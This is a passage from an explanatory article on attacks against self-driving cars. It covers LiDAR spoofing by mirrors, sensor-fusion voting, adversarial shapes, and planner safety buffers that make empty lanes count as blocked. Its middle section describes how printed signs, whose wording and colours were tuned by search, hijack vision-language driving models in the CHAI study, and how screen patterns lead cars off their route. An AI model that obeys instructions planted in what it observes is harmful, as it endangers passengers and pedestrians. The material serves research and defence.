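A distance sensor can also go wrong when every echo comes from its own pulse. The formula assumes that light travelled in a straight line, and a mirror breaks that assumption. If a pulse hits a tilted mirror 10 metres ahead, bounces sideways to a wall 8 metres from the mirror, and returns the same way, it travels 36 metres in 120 nanoseconds. The LiDAR therefore records a point 18 metres straight ahead, where there may be nothing. The mirror itself may send back too little light to register, so the LiDAR can miss a real obstacle while reporting a false one.

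*MirrorGuard* (2026) presents software that removes such false points when they come from a deliberately placed mirror. Timing randomisation and fingerprints would not detect these points, because the light came from the LiDAR itself. Shop windows, polished vehicles and standing water can produce similar reflections without an attacker, and radar can also register false objects when radio waves bounce off a metal barrier or tunnel wall.

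Droplets in spray and steam scatter part of each lidar pulse back early, so a dense plume from a manhole or a lorry's wheels can look like a solid object. Radar is less affected, so the two sensors' readings may conflict, and the car has to determine which is correct.

### When sensors disagree

Suppose the LiDAR reports an obstacle and the camera doesn't. The simplest rules are to brake if either sensor reports one, or only if both do. As an invented example, let each sensor miss a real obstacle 1% of the time and report a false one 0.1% of the time, with errors that are independent of one another:

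| Rule | Real obstacle missed | False obstacle accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 0.1% |
| Either of two is enough | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Both of two must agree | 2% | 0.0001% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

If a car brakes whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle, it very rarely misses a real one, but its false alarm rate doubles to 0.2%. At ten decisions a second, that would mean a false obstacle every 50 seconds. If the car brakes only when the sensors agree, it has almost no false alarms but misses twice as many obstacles. An attacker can exploit either rule by deceiving one sensor, creating a false obstacle under the first rule or hiding a real one under the second. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian behaved as though one sensor's alarm was enough.

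A majority vote among three sensors is better at avoiding both false and missing obstacles, and an attacker has to deceive two sensors. But this advantage depends on all three being able to detect the object. If darkness blinds the camera, the LiDAR and radar must agree, just as in a two-sensor system that requires agreement.

A more refined system weighs each report by how reliable it is. Suppose the chance of an obstacle at some spot is 1 in 1,000 before any sensor reports. With the error rates above, a LiDAR report raises that to about 50%. If the camera then reports nothing in good daylight, the chance drops to about 1%. At night, when the camera might miss half of all obstacles, the chance drops only to about 33%, which is far too high to keep driving at speed. The calculation assumes the LiDAR's usual rate of false reports, which doesn't apply while someone is aiming a laser at the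 sensor.

Real systems combine sensor data using either written rules or trained networks (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*). Apollo and Autoware use rules. Networks can combine the data at an earlier stage and may be more accurate.

According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Cyber Attacks Can Fool LiDAR on Autonomous Vehicles*, a driving system that compares LiDAR points with the camera image can normally recognise an attack if the false points are wildly inconsistent with the image, but carefully placed points can get past this check. This is probably because a camera measures direction well but doesn't measure distance directly. If a real car is 40 metres ahead, false LiDAR points 15 metres ahead in the same direction are consistent with the camera image, which shows a car in that direction.

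Adding more LiDARs may protect a car less than expected. Sato and colleagues point out that LiDARs interfere with one another when they scan the same area, so usually only one covers each part of the scene. Combining different kinds of sensor is more useful. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* argues that attacking camera, LiDAR and radar at once with separate existing methods would be difficult, expensive and conspicuous. No combination of sensors helps against moved cones or a box by the road, because these objects are real.

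### One shape that fools two sensors

An attacker doesn't need a separate method for each sensor if one object can mislead both. Paint hardly affects LiDAR, but a change in shape alters both the camera image and the pattern of laser echoes. Cao and colleagues used this to design objects that neither sensor's model would detect. A computer reshaped an ordinary traffic cone, bench or child's toy car, moving the points on its surface by about 3.4 centimetres on average.

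The researchers digitally inserted each type of object into 100 recorded road scenes, usually 7 metres ahead. They counted a success only if both the camera model and the LiDAR model missed the object, because then no rule for combining the two could have recovered it. Both models missed the cone and the bench in every scene, and the toy car in 91% to 97%. Random dents of similar size worked only 8% of the time, so ordinary damage is unlikely to hide a cone this way. In a survey, 105 people found the altered cone as innocent-looking as a normal one.

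The physical evidence is more limited. On a real road, a vehicle using LiDAR without a camera detected an ordinary 75-centimetre cube in 84 of 99 scans but a specially shaped one in only 1 of 108. To test LiDAR and a camera together, the researchers built a miniature road with a cone at less than one-sixth of full size. The two models missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while at least one of them detected the normal cone at 19. Those positions correspond to only 3 to 3.5 metres in front of a full-size car, which is too close to test whether it could have stopped.

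In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h and stopped for the normal cone every time. This shows that the error can affect the driving decision, but not that a real car would make the same error. Hitting an ordinary plastic cone would do little harm, so the danger depends on what the object is made of or hides.

The researchers knew the models they attacked. Objects designed to fool one combination of camera and LiDAR models also fooled another about 75% of the time. But the four combinations used only two camera models and two LiDAR models, so two-thirds of the possible transfers from one combination to another kept one of the original models. This is a much easier test than attacking an unfamiliar commercial car. The study also left out radar and systems that use a trained network to combine sensors.

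Defences helped only partly. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the altered cone's success rate from 100% to 66% without making the normal cone harder to detect. Retraining a camera model on altered objects reduced the bench's success rate to 69%. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs that view the object from different positions. It should be harder for one shape to fool every sensor at once, although they note that shape affects radar echoes too.

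## Driving models that read text or steer directly from images

The attacks described so far mislead the software that identifies signs, lane lines or obstacles, and the planner then acts on the wrong result. Some newer systems don't need that separate step. Some of them use a single trained network to turn camera images into a path. Others use a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text and produces written instructions for what the car should do.

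### How a sign can become an instruction

In a conventional system, the sign recogniser chooses from a fixed list of labels. If someone holds up a board with a sentence on it, the recogniser either ignores the board or gives it the nearest label, so the planner never receives the sentence.

A vision-language model, by contrast, uses one component to convert the camera image into lists of numbers and another to convert the operator's written question, such as what the car should do next, into lists of the same kind. A language model then processes both together and writes an answer. The designers intend the question as an instruction and the picture as evidence, but nothing in the calculation strictly enforces that difference, so the model may treat words on the board as part of its instructions. Chatbots have the same weakness, known as prompt injection, in which text that a model was only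 supposed to read changes what it does.

A network that outputs a path without using language can't follow a written instruction in this way, but a pattern in the image can still shift its path, even if the pattern doesn't look like an object. The network also doesn't have to list the signs and objects it detected, and without that list its errors are harder to trace.

An "end-to-end" driving system can still have separate modules whose outputs engineers can inspect. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI, points out that the term describes a way of training, in which error signals pass back through the whole network.

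### Which cars use such models

Axios lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end driving models. The slower of the two models in Waymo's cars is a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this model's output as "hints" for unusual situations and says such models judge positions too poorly to drive on their own.

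The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies the new Mercedes-Benz CLA with an end-to-end system for core driving and a conventional safety system that runs in parallel. Electrek reports that the driver must still pay attention at all times, and that the CLA is the first production car to include Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of models that reason about a scene before choosing a path. But SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (2026) describes Alpamayo as more of a teacher model that carmakers can adapt. According to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on a Japanese industry summit, the newest version has 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and NVIDIA compresses it to about 2 billion for use in a car. It is unclear from these accounts how much of the reasoning remains after compression, or how much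 it affects the CLA's steering.

The Chinese carmaker XPENG planned to start sending its second-generation driving model to customers in March 2026, as Monika reports in *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*. Volkswagen will be the first outside customer, according to TechNode's *Volkswagen becomes launch customer for XPeng's VLA 2.0 model* (2026). Earlier models of this type translated the scene into language before choosing an action, but XPENG says its new one skips that step.

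The companies disclose much less about how a manipulated scene might affect these models. Waymo's published accounts don't explain whether words on a poster can influence the hints, or how much weight a hint carries. Slides from a 2026 Waymo talk include a diagram with the labels "text prompts" and "rationales & text tokens", so the model evidently uses text in some way, but the labels don't show how. Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI couldn't find any details of how it works.

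### What general knowledge adds

Companies accept these uncertainties because general knowledge can help with scenes that nobody collected training pictures for. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside an open lane. A system that considers only free space would drive past it, while the vision-language model can suggest turning round or taking another route. Vanhoucke's slides for a 2025 talk, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, show a model that reads a parking sign and works out whether the car may stop there on a Wednesday afternoon. A fixed list of sign labels would need an entry for every combination of days and hours to do the same.

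Understanding AI also reports that Waymo's research model EMMA, which turns camera images into driving paths, handled scenes such as an officer directing traffic round a crash much better than a traditional modular system. But its poor spatial reasoning and heavy computing needs made it unsuitable for commercial cars. General knowledge might also have helped the Waymo car that apparently located every cone correctly but failed to interpret them.

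Most of this evidence is examples that companies chose themselves, so it shows what the models can do but not how often they do it. A model's driving also doesn't always reflect what it describes in words. In the tests by Theodoridis and colleagues, the Alpamayo models often mentioned an inserted pedestrian but still planned an unsafe path.

The ability to read text lets a car act on an unfamiliar notice about a flooded road, but it also creates a new risk that the car will act on a false notice.

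### Printed words that override a driving decision

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily a printed sign could take over a vision-language model's decisions. The study assumes an attacker who can put a sign where the camera will see it, but can't touch the vehicle or break into its software. The attacker can send test questions to the same model beforehand, and knows the task and the written instructions that the operator gives the model. Knowing the task and instructions is plausible for a product built on a public model, but less plausible for a robotaxi with private software.

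A sign that simply gives an order often fails. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a board telling it to go on, but it obeyed the same text after the researchers changed the board's colours. They used software to search for wording and colours that worked across many pictures of a scene. Wording generally mattered more than colour. When GPT-4o had to choose a rooftop for a drone to land on, signs with tuned colours but poor wording succeeded 6% of the time, signs with better wording in plain colours about 26%, and signs with both better wording and tuned colours 73%. Alvaro Cardenas, who co-led the work, says in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* that the team doesn't yet understand why the models behave this way.

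The researchers tested GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5, on three tasks. For driving, they used a research system called DriveLM, which shows the model six camera images and asks it a series of questions before requesting an action. The other tasks were choosing a safe roof for a drone's emergency landing and identifying a police car from the air. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, on pictures that the researchers had not used to design the signs:

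| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

The GPT-4o results are strong, but the InternVL driving result is much weaker than it looks. InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign in the picture, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. The rates with and without the sign each have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If that is right, models may become more vulnerable to such signs as they get better at reading, unless they also get better at judging which text to obey.

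The driving test used still photographs from nuScenes with signs added digitally, although the paper groups its result with the simulations. Only the drone landing had a closed-loop test, which ran in a flight simulator. The drone landed on the safer roof every time without a sign, but a sign diverted it to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs.

Signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so bystanders might not understand an instruction that the model follows. A conventional adversarial patch did much worse. On a third model, LLaVA, a patch covering 5.5% of the picture changed the landing decision in 10% of cases, and even one covering 64% did so in only 40%.

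For a physical test, the researchers printed signs and placed them in front of a small robotic car in a university corridor. Another robotic vehicle stood in its way, so the right command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o output a command to proceed in 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with a sign on the vehicle ahead and 93% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with a sign on the vehicle and 42% with one beside the route.

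These percentages appear to count the model's commands in response to photographs from the car's camera, not physical crashes. In the cases without an attack, the researchers also removed the objects that carried the signs. A poster with neutral text would have been a better comparison, although wording made a large difference in the landing task, which suggests that the words caused most of the effect.

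The Decoder's headline, *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, overstates the result because Burbano and colleagues didn't use a full-size car. They also used GPT-4o and InternVL, two general-purpose models, without training them for driving. They argue that such training alone wouldn't remove the weakness, but they didn't test this.

### Recognising the danger and driving on

In several of these examples, the model identified the hazard but still chose an unsafe action. In the corridor, GPT-4o identified the vehicle ahead and wrote that moving forward could cause a collision. It then took the sign to mean that going forward was safe, and told the car to proceed. In one of the street photographs, it chose to brake for people on a crossing when there was no sign. With a sign in the picture, it still identified the pedestrians but chose to turn left, which was unsafe because they were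 crossing. It cited the traffic signals to justify the turn.

An engineer who checked only whether the system had detected the pedestrians would find nothing wrong. Confirming their position with LiDAR wouldn't help unless another part of the system could overrule the command.

The model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so these examples don't prove that it weighed the danger and then dismissed it. But they show that a model can describe a hazard correctly and still make an unsafe decision.

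### A car led off its route

An attacker doesn't need words to control a car that steers from images. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), including several of the CHAI researchers, used changing patterns on a screen to lead a vehicle to a different destination while it kept driving more or less normally. They worry that passengers in an unfamiliar city might not notice a wrong turn.

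The attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim, with the screen and a camera on the back of the vehicle. In the main tests, the attacker has a copy of the victim's driving model or one that behaves similarly, but can't see the victim's planned route or its decisions during the drive. The researchers compute patterns in advance, each meant to pull the steering in a particular direction. On the road, their software tracks the victim's movement and changes the pattern when the victim departs from the attacker's route. This feedback is the main difference from a sticker or road patch, which can't adjust if the car reacts too weakly. At red lights and stop signs, the screen switches off and the attacker's vehicle stops, so that both vehicles appear to obey the law.

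Sun and colleagues tested this in the driving simulator CARLA on 39 false routes with one to three junctions. They attacked SimLingo, which is built on a small vision-language model, and TCP, an image network that doesn't use language. They counted an attack as successful if the car came within about six metres of the attacker's chosen destination before time ran out. The attack succeeded on 34 of the 39 routes against each model.

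The attacks worked less often on longer routes. Across both models, they succeeded 25 of 26 times with one junction, 23 of 26 with two and 20 of 26 with three. If each further junction reduced the chance of success at the same average rate, an attack across ten junctions would work about 42% of the time. Some of the failures came from simulator crashes, so this rough figure may be too low.

The victim car did not appear to drive much worse than usual. It ran no red lights, but at two of five stop signs it did not stop a second time after the vehicle ahead had moved off. Sun and colleagues recorded an average of 44 hard brakes during attacks, compared with 97 when the same model drove the same routes without an attack. They take this as evidence that passengers might not notice the attack. But the simulated car drove roughly even when it was not under attack, so a passenger used to a smooth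 commercial taxi might notice more.

The main results don't include simulated runs with a blank screen on the vehicle ahead. Some driving models may tend to follow the car in front, and those runs would show how much of the success came from that tendency. The patterns clearly had some effect, because the steering changed in the intended direction after 73% of pattern changes for SimLingo and 78% for TCP.

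Sun and colleagues ran their physical test with a Donkey Car, a small hobbyist robot, rather than a commercial car. They used two indoor tracks and a phone as the screen on the vehicle ahead. The robot was set to go straight throughout. On one track, the patterns turned its steering an average of about 20 degrees left and then 13 degrees right, and on the other 10 degrees right. This confirms that a pattern on a real screen can steer a real vehicle, but the robot didn't have to deal with traffic or follow a route to a destination.

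There is also limited evidence that these attacks work on a model the attacker doesn't know. Patterns made for one version of TCP usually worked on two others, but all three used the same type of image network. A robotaxi that combines cameras with LiDAR and a detailed map would be quite a different target.

### Separating instructions from observations

The simplest defence against printed commands is to remove all text from the images before the model receives them, but the car would then lose much of the ability that justified using a vision-language model. Road workers hold up boards that the car needs to read, and it has to respond to people it has never encountered before.

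Authentication has a similar limit. A home device can learn to obey only members of the household, but Burbano and colleagues point out that a public street has no fixed list of trusted people. They conclude that the system must judge whether an instruction suits the vehicle's physical situation and task. They suggest filters for text in images, training that discourages models from obeying it, and defences with mathematical guarantees, but they tested none of these against CHAI.

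A narrower rule might prevent the most dangerous cases. The system could treat words in the scene as unverified claims that could make the car more cautious but never less. A sign could then slow the car, stop it or prompt a request for remote assistance, but it couldn't make the car ignore a detected person or a red light. In the corridor test, this rule would have kept the robot where it was, provided that something other than the vision-language model enforced it. But a false order to stop would still work, and a car might refuse to follow a genuine sign directing traffic past a broken signal.

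Removing the language step, as XPENG has done, takes away the written command that CHAI is designed to change. But the results on TCP show that patterns can also steer a network that uses no language. An image filter gave TCP little protection. With the filter, attacks succeeded on 9 of 14 routes, down from 13, and in four of the five failed attacks, the car had already covered at least 98% of the false route.

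### Checking the path with rules

Another approach is to have a separate layer check the trained model's proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo's validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and is meant to block any that risks a collision. In NVIDIA's design, according to Nikkei Business, a conventional system and a reasoning system each produce a path, and an arbitration layer chooses between them.

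How well such a layer works depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the driving model. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 decisions, and the layer misses one dangerous path in 100. If the errors are independent, the layer lets through a dangerous path once in a million decisions. But if half of the dangerous paths come from false information that the layer also relies on, it will miss all of those and let through a dangerous path about once in 20,000 decisions, which is 50 times as often.

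Waymo describes its path-checking layer as independent, but also as AI-based. The model that generates the car's paths also produces signals for checking them, so the model and the layer may share some errors. Waymo gives no figures for how often the layer rejects a path, or how often those rejections are wrong.

A rule layer should be most useful against commands like those in CHAI. The left turn across the occupied crossing would break an ordinary rule about pedestrians, so the layer could block it regardless of the sign, as long as the layer had its own reliable information about where the people were.

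A rule layer would be much less useful against route hijacking, because a wrong turn can be legal and safe. To detect the attack, the car would have to compare its position with its planned route over several junctions. Sun and colleagues suggest checks over longer distances that combine vision with maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors. Roadworks also force cars off their planned routes, so one unexpected turn would be weak evidence of an attack, but several in a row behind the same vehicle would be a good reason to alert remote staff. A false instruction to stop could also get past the rule layer, since a stationary car is unlikely to hit anything and often breaks no traffic law.

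## Safety margins that make an open road count as blocked

A car can also stop needlessly when its perception places every object correctly and no false sign misleads it, because its planner can treat an empty lane as too narrow to drive through. Wan and colleagues call this semantic denial of service when someone can cause it deliberately. An ordinary denial-of-service attack makes a computer system unavailable, for example by flooding a website with requests. In the semantic kind, the software keeps running normally, but the car brakes hard, stops permanently, or gives up a turn or lane change that its route requires.

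In their study, the attacker may only add ordinary things to the scene, such as boxes, parked bicycles or another car, and must follow traffic rules. A box in the middle of the lane doesn't count as an attack, because any car should stop for it.

### An empty lane that measures too narrow

The clearest example comes from the open-source system Apollo. One part of its planner checks whether the lane has room for the car. It starts with the lane's two edges as the limits of the drivable space, then adds a safety buffer of 0.4 metres to the lane-facing side of each stationary object nearby. If a buffer reaches into the lane, the planner moves the limit on that side inwards. If the remaining space is narrower than the car, which is 2.11 metres wide by default, the planner treats the lane as blocked.

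Wan and colleagues applied this check to a lane 2.7 metres wide, which they give as the minimum for urban roads. Suppose a cardboard box stands just outside each edge. The two buffers then leave

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

The car needs 2.11 metres, so the planner treats the lane as blocked even though it is empty. On a single-lane road the car has nowhere else to go, so it stops and stays there.

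For any lane of width W, buffer b and car width c, two objects at the edges block an empty lane if

W − 2b < c

The largest buffer that keeps the lane open is therefore (W − c) / 2, which is (2.7 − 2.11) / 2 = 0.295 metres here. This is also the gap on each side of a car driving in the middle. Apollo requires 0.4 metres of clearance from each box, which is more than the lane can provide.

By the same arithmetic, a lane counts as blocked only under narrow conditions. One box leaves 2.3 metres, so the lane stays open. Two boxes placed symmetrically have to stand within about 10 centimetres of the lane edges, and a lane wider than 2.91 metres stays open whatever stands beside it. But in Apollo 6.0 the two boxes can be up to 5 metres apart along the road.

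Autoware, the other system in the study, has a similar flaw, with a much larger buffer of 1.2 metres. Wan and colleagues calculate that two objects can block a single-lane road up to 4.35 metres wide, which is wider than most ordinary lanes. In a 2.7-metre lane, each object can stand more than 80 centimetres outside the edge and the car will still treat the road as blocked.

Some caution is reasonable, since a careful driver might also slow down for a gap with 30 centimetres to spare on each side, but the driver would then go through.

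### Searching for needless stops

Wan and colleagues built PlanFuzz to find such cases automatically. It is a fuzzer, a program that feeds large numbers of generated inputs to another program and checks for failures. Fuzzers usually check for crashes, which are easy to recognise. But a needless stop looks like a sensible one, so PlanFuzz first needs a definition of when the car should proceed.

The researchers give that definition in rules they call planning invariants. Each rule specifies a driving situation, the objects that may be present, and what the car should keep doing. For example, a car following a single-lane road should keep driving if every stationary object is outside the lane and no person or vehicle is in the way or about to be. The researchers based the rules on ordinary driving norms and wrote them for eight situations, including lane changes, junctions and parking.

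PlanFuzz then places objects at random and moves any that break the rule to the nearest permitted position. In later rounds it shifts the objects slightly, and if a shift would push a box into the road, it moves the box across to the other side. It gives the planner the exact position and size of each object, so a perception error cannot cause a stop.

Random placement alone would be slow, because the planner's output stays at "go" until it switches to "stop". PlanFuzz reads values inside the planner's code to measure how close each scene came to a stop. In the 2.7-metre lane, boxes 25 centimetres outside each edge leave 2.4 metres, which is 29 centimetres more than the car needs. Boxes 15 centimetres outside leave only 9 centimetres to spare. The car drives on in both cases, but PlanFuzz ranks the second scene higher and varies it further. At 5 centimetres, the remaining width is 2 metres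 and the car stops.

The researchers removed parts of PlanFuzz's design one at a time to see how much each helped. The full tool took an average of 46 seconds to find a flaw. It took 208 seconds without the closeness measure and 165 seconds without the step that makes objects obey the rules. A standard fuzzer with neither feature found nothing in 24 hours. All these runs began from scenes in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded, which gives it some advantage but could hardly explain the standard fuzzer's failure.

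The method needs the planner's source code, so it is mainly a tool for developers. It can find flaws but can't prove that none remain, and it returns only some examples of harmful placements.

### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested the planners in Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware. All three were vulnerable, and the tool found nine separate flaws. Eight of them can keep the car from reaching its destination, seven by stopping it permanently. The ninth causes an emergency stop.

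| Planner | What the car is doing | What triggers the flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following its lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | A car following behind | Never changes lane |
| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle by using the oncoming lane | Another vehicle or object in front of the stopped one | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | The same | An object off the road | Permanent stop |
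| Apollo | Crossing at a traffic light | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing at a traffic light | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Waiting at a stop sign | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following its lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following its lane | Vehicles in other lanes | Emergency stop |

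Only the fourth flaw looks like a programming mistake. The code behind the other eight does what its designers intended, but its thresholds or assumptions are too cautious.

The researchers checked every flaw by hand and found no false alarms, but that result depends on their rules, some of which are easier to accept than others. Few people would argue that a car should wait for a parked bicycle. A pedestrian standing beside a crossing is a harder case, because the person may be about to step out and many drivers would wait for a moment. Waiting indefinitely is still a flaw, but people could reasonably disagree about when the car should start moving.

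### Boxes, bicycles and a car behind

Wan and colleagues then built full scenes in a driving simulator to test three of the flaws. They ran the complete driving software, including perception and control, more than ten times in each.

In the first scene, a car running Autoware approached two cardboard boxes beside a single-lane road. It braked as soon as it detected them and stopped about 10 metres short. It was still there half an hour later, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never have moved. *Demo*, by Wan, Shen and colleagues, also shows the sharp stop leading to a rear-end collision in the simulator.

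In the second, Apollo came to a four-way stop sign with two bicycles parked off the road. Vehicles go in the order they arrive there, so Apollo lists those that arrived before it and waits for them to leave. It counts any bicycle within 5 metres of a lane's centre as waiting in that lane, but even a typical highway lane is only 3.6 metres wide, so its edge is 1.8 metres from the centre. The parked bicycles went on the list and never left. Apollo has time limits meant to end a long wait, but two bicycles were enough to stop all of them from working.

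The third scene needed no stationary object at all. Apollo had to change lanes, and the lane it wanted was empty. Another car followed close behind in Apollo's own lane. Apollo treats a vehicle as occupying the new lane if any part of it is within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. If the lanes are 3.55 metres wide and the follower is 2.11 metres wide and centred in its lane, its nearest side is

3.55 − 2.11 / 2 = 2.495 metres

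from the centre of the new lane. That is half a centimetre inside the threshold, so Apollo abandoned the lane change and missed its turn. In a 3.6-metre lane, the follower would have to drive about 5 centimetres off centre. The car can plan a new route, but a determined follower could block every lane change on that route too. An ordinary driver who follows closely could cause the same failure once without knowing it.

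The researchers also gathered some evidence from a real vehicle. They marked out a lane 3.5 metres wide in a car park, put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and recorded LiDAR data while a person drove a Lincoln MKZ along the lane. They later ran the recording through Autoware's detection and planning software. In every frame, the software located both objects correctly and planned to stop. This supports the claim that perception was not at fault, but it wasn't a closed-loop test, because Autoware did not control the car.

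Qi Alfred Chen, who co-wrote the study, says in Route Fifty's *Roadside Objects Can Trick Driverless Cars* that a vehicle can't tell whether objects were left by accident or on purpose. Two bins put out for collection would stop the car just as two boxes placed by an attacker would, and the same repair would fix both problems.

### The freezing robot problem

Unlike boxes, people move, so a planner also has to leave room for where they might go. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem in robots that move through crowds. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner treats every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, although a usable path typically exists.

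Uncertainty about where people will move can also make an open path count as blocked. Suppose three people, each half a metre wide, walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 6 metres wide. For every second the robot predicts ahead, it adds 25 centimetres of uncertainty to each side of each person. Three seconds ahead, each person might be anywhere in a strip 2 metres wide. The three strips together fill the corridor and leave the robot no way through, even though each margin is sensible by itself, as with Apollo's buffers.

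*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion". Better prediction helps in sparse crowds, but Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that uncertainty has little to do with the underlying problem, because a robot could freeze even if it knew exactly where everyone was going to walk. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, so the robot has to go round them, even if they would have moved aside for it. As more people enter a fixed space, their paths use up the remaining room, and uncertainty makes this worse.

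The missing element is that people respond to one another. Trautman's model first predicts each person's path separately, then makes any combination of paths less likely if it brings two people, or a person and the robot, too close together. For each pair at each moment, it multiplies the probability by

1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between them, h sets how much room they keep, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two would be in the same place, about 0.4 at a distance of h, and almost 1 at three times h. Combinations in which everyone shifts a little to make room therefore become more likely, and some of them contain a path for the robot.

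Trautman tested several planners in 488 runs in a university cafeteria. With almost one person per square metre, the best version of the cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Extra caution did not make that robot safer, probably because the robot made sudden detours to avoid people. In one example, a robot that didn't expect people to make way ran into a wall.

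*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) extends the problem to self-driving cars among pedestrians. Proxemics is the study of how much distance people keep from one another. Game theory applies because each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If pedestrians learn that a car always gives way, they have little reason to wait for it, and on a busy street the car may hardly move. The cafeteria results don't transfer directly to cars, because a small robot at walking pace can stop almost at once and does little damage if it misjudges someone.

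### What each repair risks

The simplest way to fix the lane check is to reduce the buffer to 0.295 metres or less on each side, so that the 2.7-metre lane counts as open. But Wan and colleagues warn that developers may have tuned the existing values for safety, so reducing them could cause collisions. The buffer has to allow for errors in the measured position of the box, in the car's estimate of its own position, and in the steering. With a 0.295-metre buffer, three errors of 0.1 metres in the same direction would be enough for the car to hit the box.

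Wan and colleagues suggest making the buffer depend on speed, since a slower car needs less clearance. As an invented example, let the buffer in metres be

b = 0.15 + 0.02 × v

with the speed v in metres per second. At 45 km/h the buffer is 0.4 metres, the same as Apollo's. At 26 km/h it is just under 0.295, so the car could slow down and drive between the boxes. The planner would have to judge the gap at the speed it could slow to, not its current speed, or it might still count the lane as blocked. It might also switch back and forth between passing and stopping as its speed changed. A designer can prevent this by using a slightly smaller buffer once the car has committed to passing.

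A smaller gap brings the car closer to things that may not be what they seem and leaves it less time to react if a child steps out from behind the box. Wan and colleagues leave the design of such a buffer to future work because it also has to account for vehicle size and road conditions.

The car can also creep forward, which can give its sensors a better view and shows other road users that it intends to go. At 5 km/h, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes firmly stops in about 60 centimetres. Creeping doesn't help with Apollo's lane check unless the buffer also shrinks, because the remaining width stays 1.9 metres at any speed. It is more useful at the stop sign, where the car could edge out and watch whether the bicycles move. The danger there is that one of the bicycles has a rider who was waiting for a turn, or that the car stops again with its front end in the path of crossing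 traffic.

Modelling cooperation carries the most serious risk, because the car would rely on other people to avoid a collision. Trautman rejects the crudest version, in which the robot assumes everyone will give way, as "overaggressive" and potentially dangerous. In his own model, the robot expects people to cooperate, but if someone keeps walking straight at it, that evidence outweighs the expectation and the robot goes round. A car has less time to gather such evidence. At 30 km/h it needs about 11 metres to stop, assuming a half-second reaction time and firm braking, so it has to recognise that a pedestrian won't step back before it gets that close.

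Another method, described by Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) in *Frozone*, predicts where pedestrians' movements could trap a robot and steers it round that area. They report that this reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios, but they tested it in simulation and on indoor robots. A car in a single lane has far less room to do this. Ignoring uncertainty to keep a car moving wouldn't be safe. Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation*, point out that treating a single forecast of each pedestrian's path as certain can make a robot overconfident and unsafe, so their planner uses a range of possible paths.

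Wan and colleagues also propose detecting suspicious arrangements, such as objects placed on both sides of a narrow lane. The car could then ask remote staff for help, but it would still treat the gap as too narrow to drive through. The detector could also raise false alarms, because bins and parked bicycles often sit in similar positions on ordinary streets.

### Newer software and newer tests

Wan and colleagues confirmed that all the flaws from Apollo 5.0 were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time. Their Autoware results are for Autoware.AI 1.14.0. Later releases of either system may have changed this logic. Since the code is open, a developer can check by looking for the buffer values and rerunning the two-box scene.

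*FuzzSense* (2025) altered simulated LiDAR data to put a false object at different places around a car in an urban scene. An object about 30 metres away and outside the lane caused no unsafe change in the car's behaviour. That is mildly reassuring about objects beside the road, but the test used one object in one scene, and Apollo's lane check also ignores a single box.

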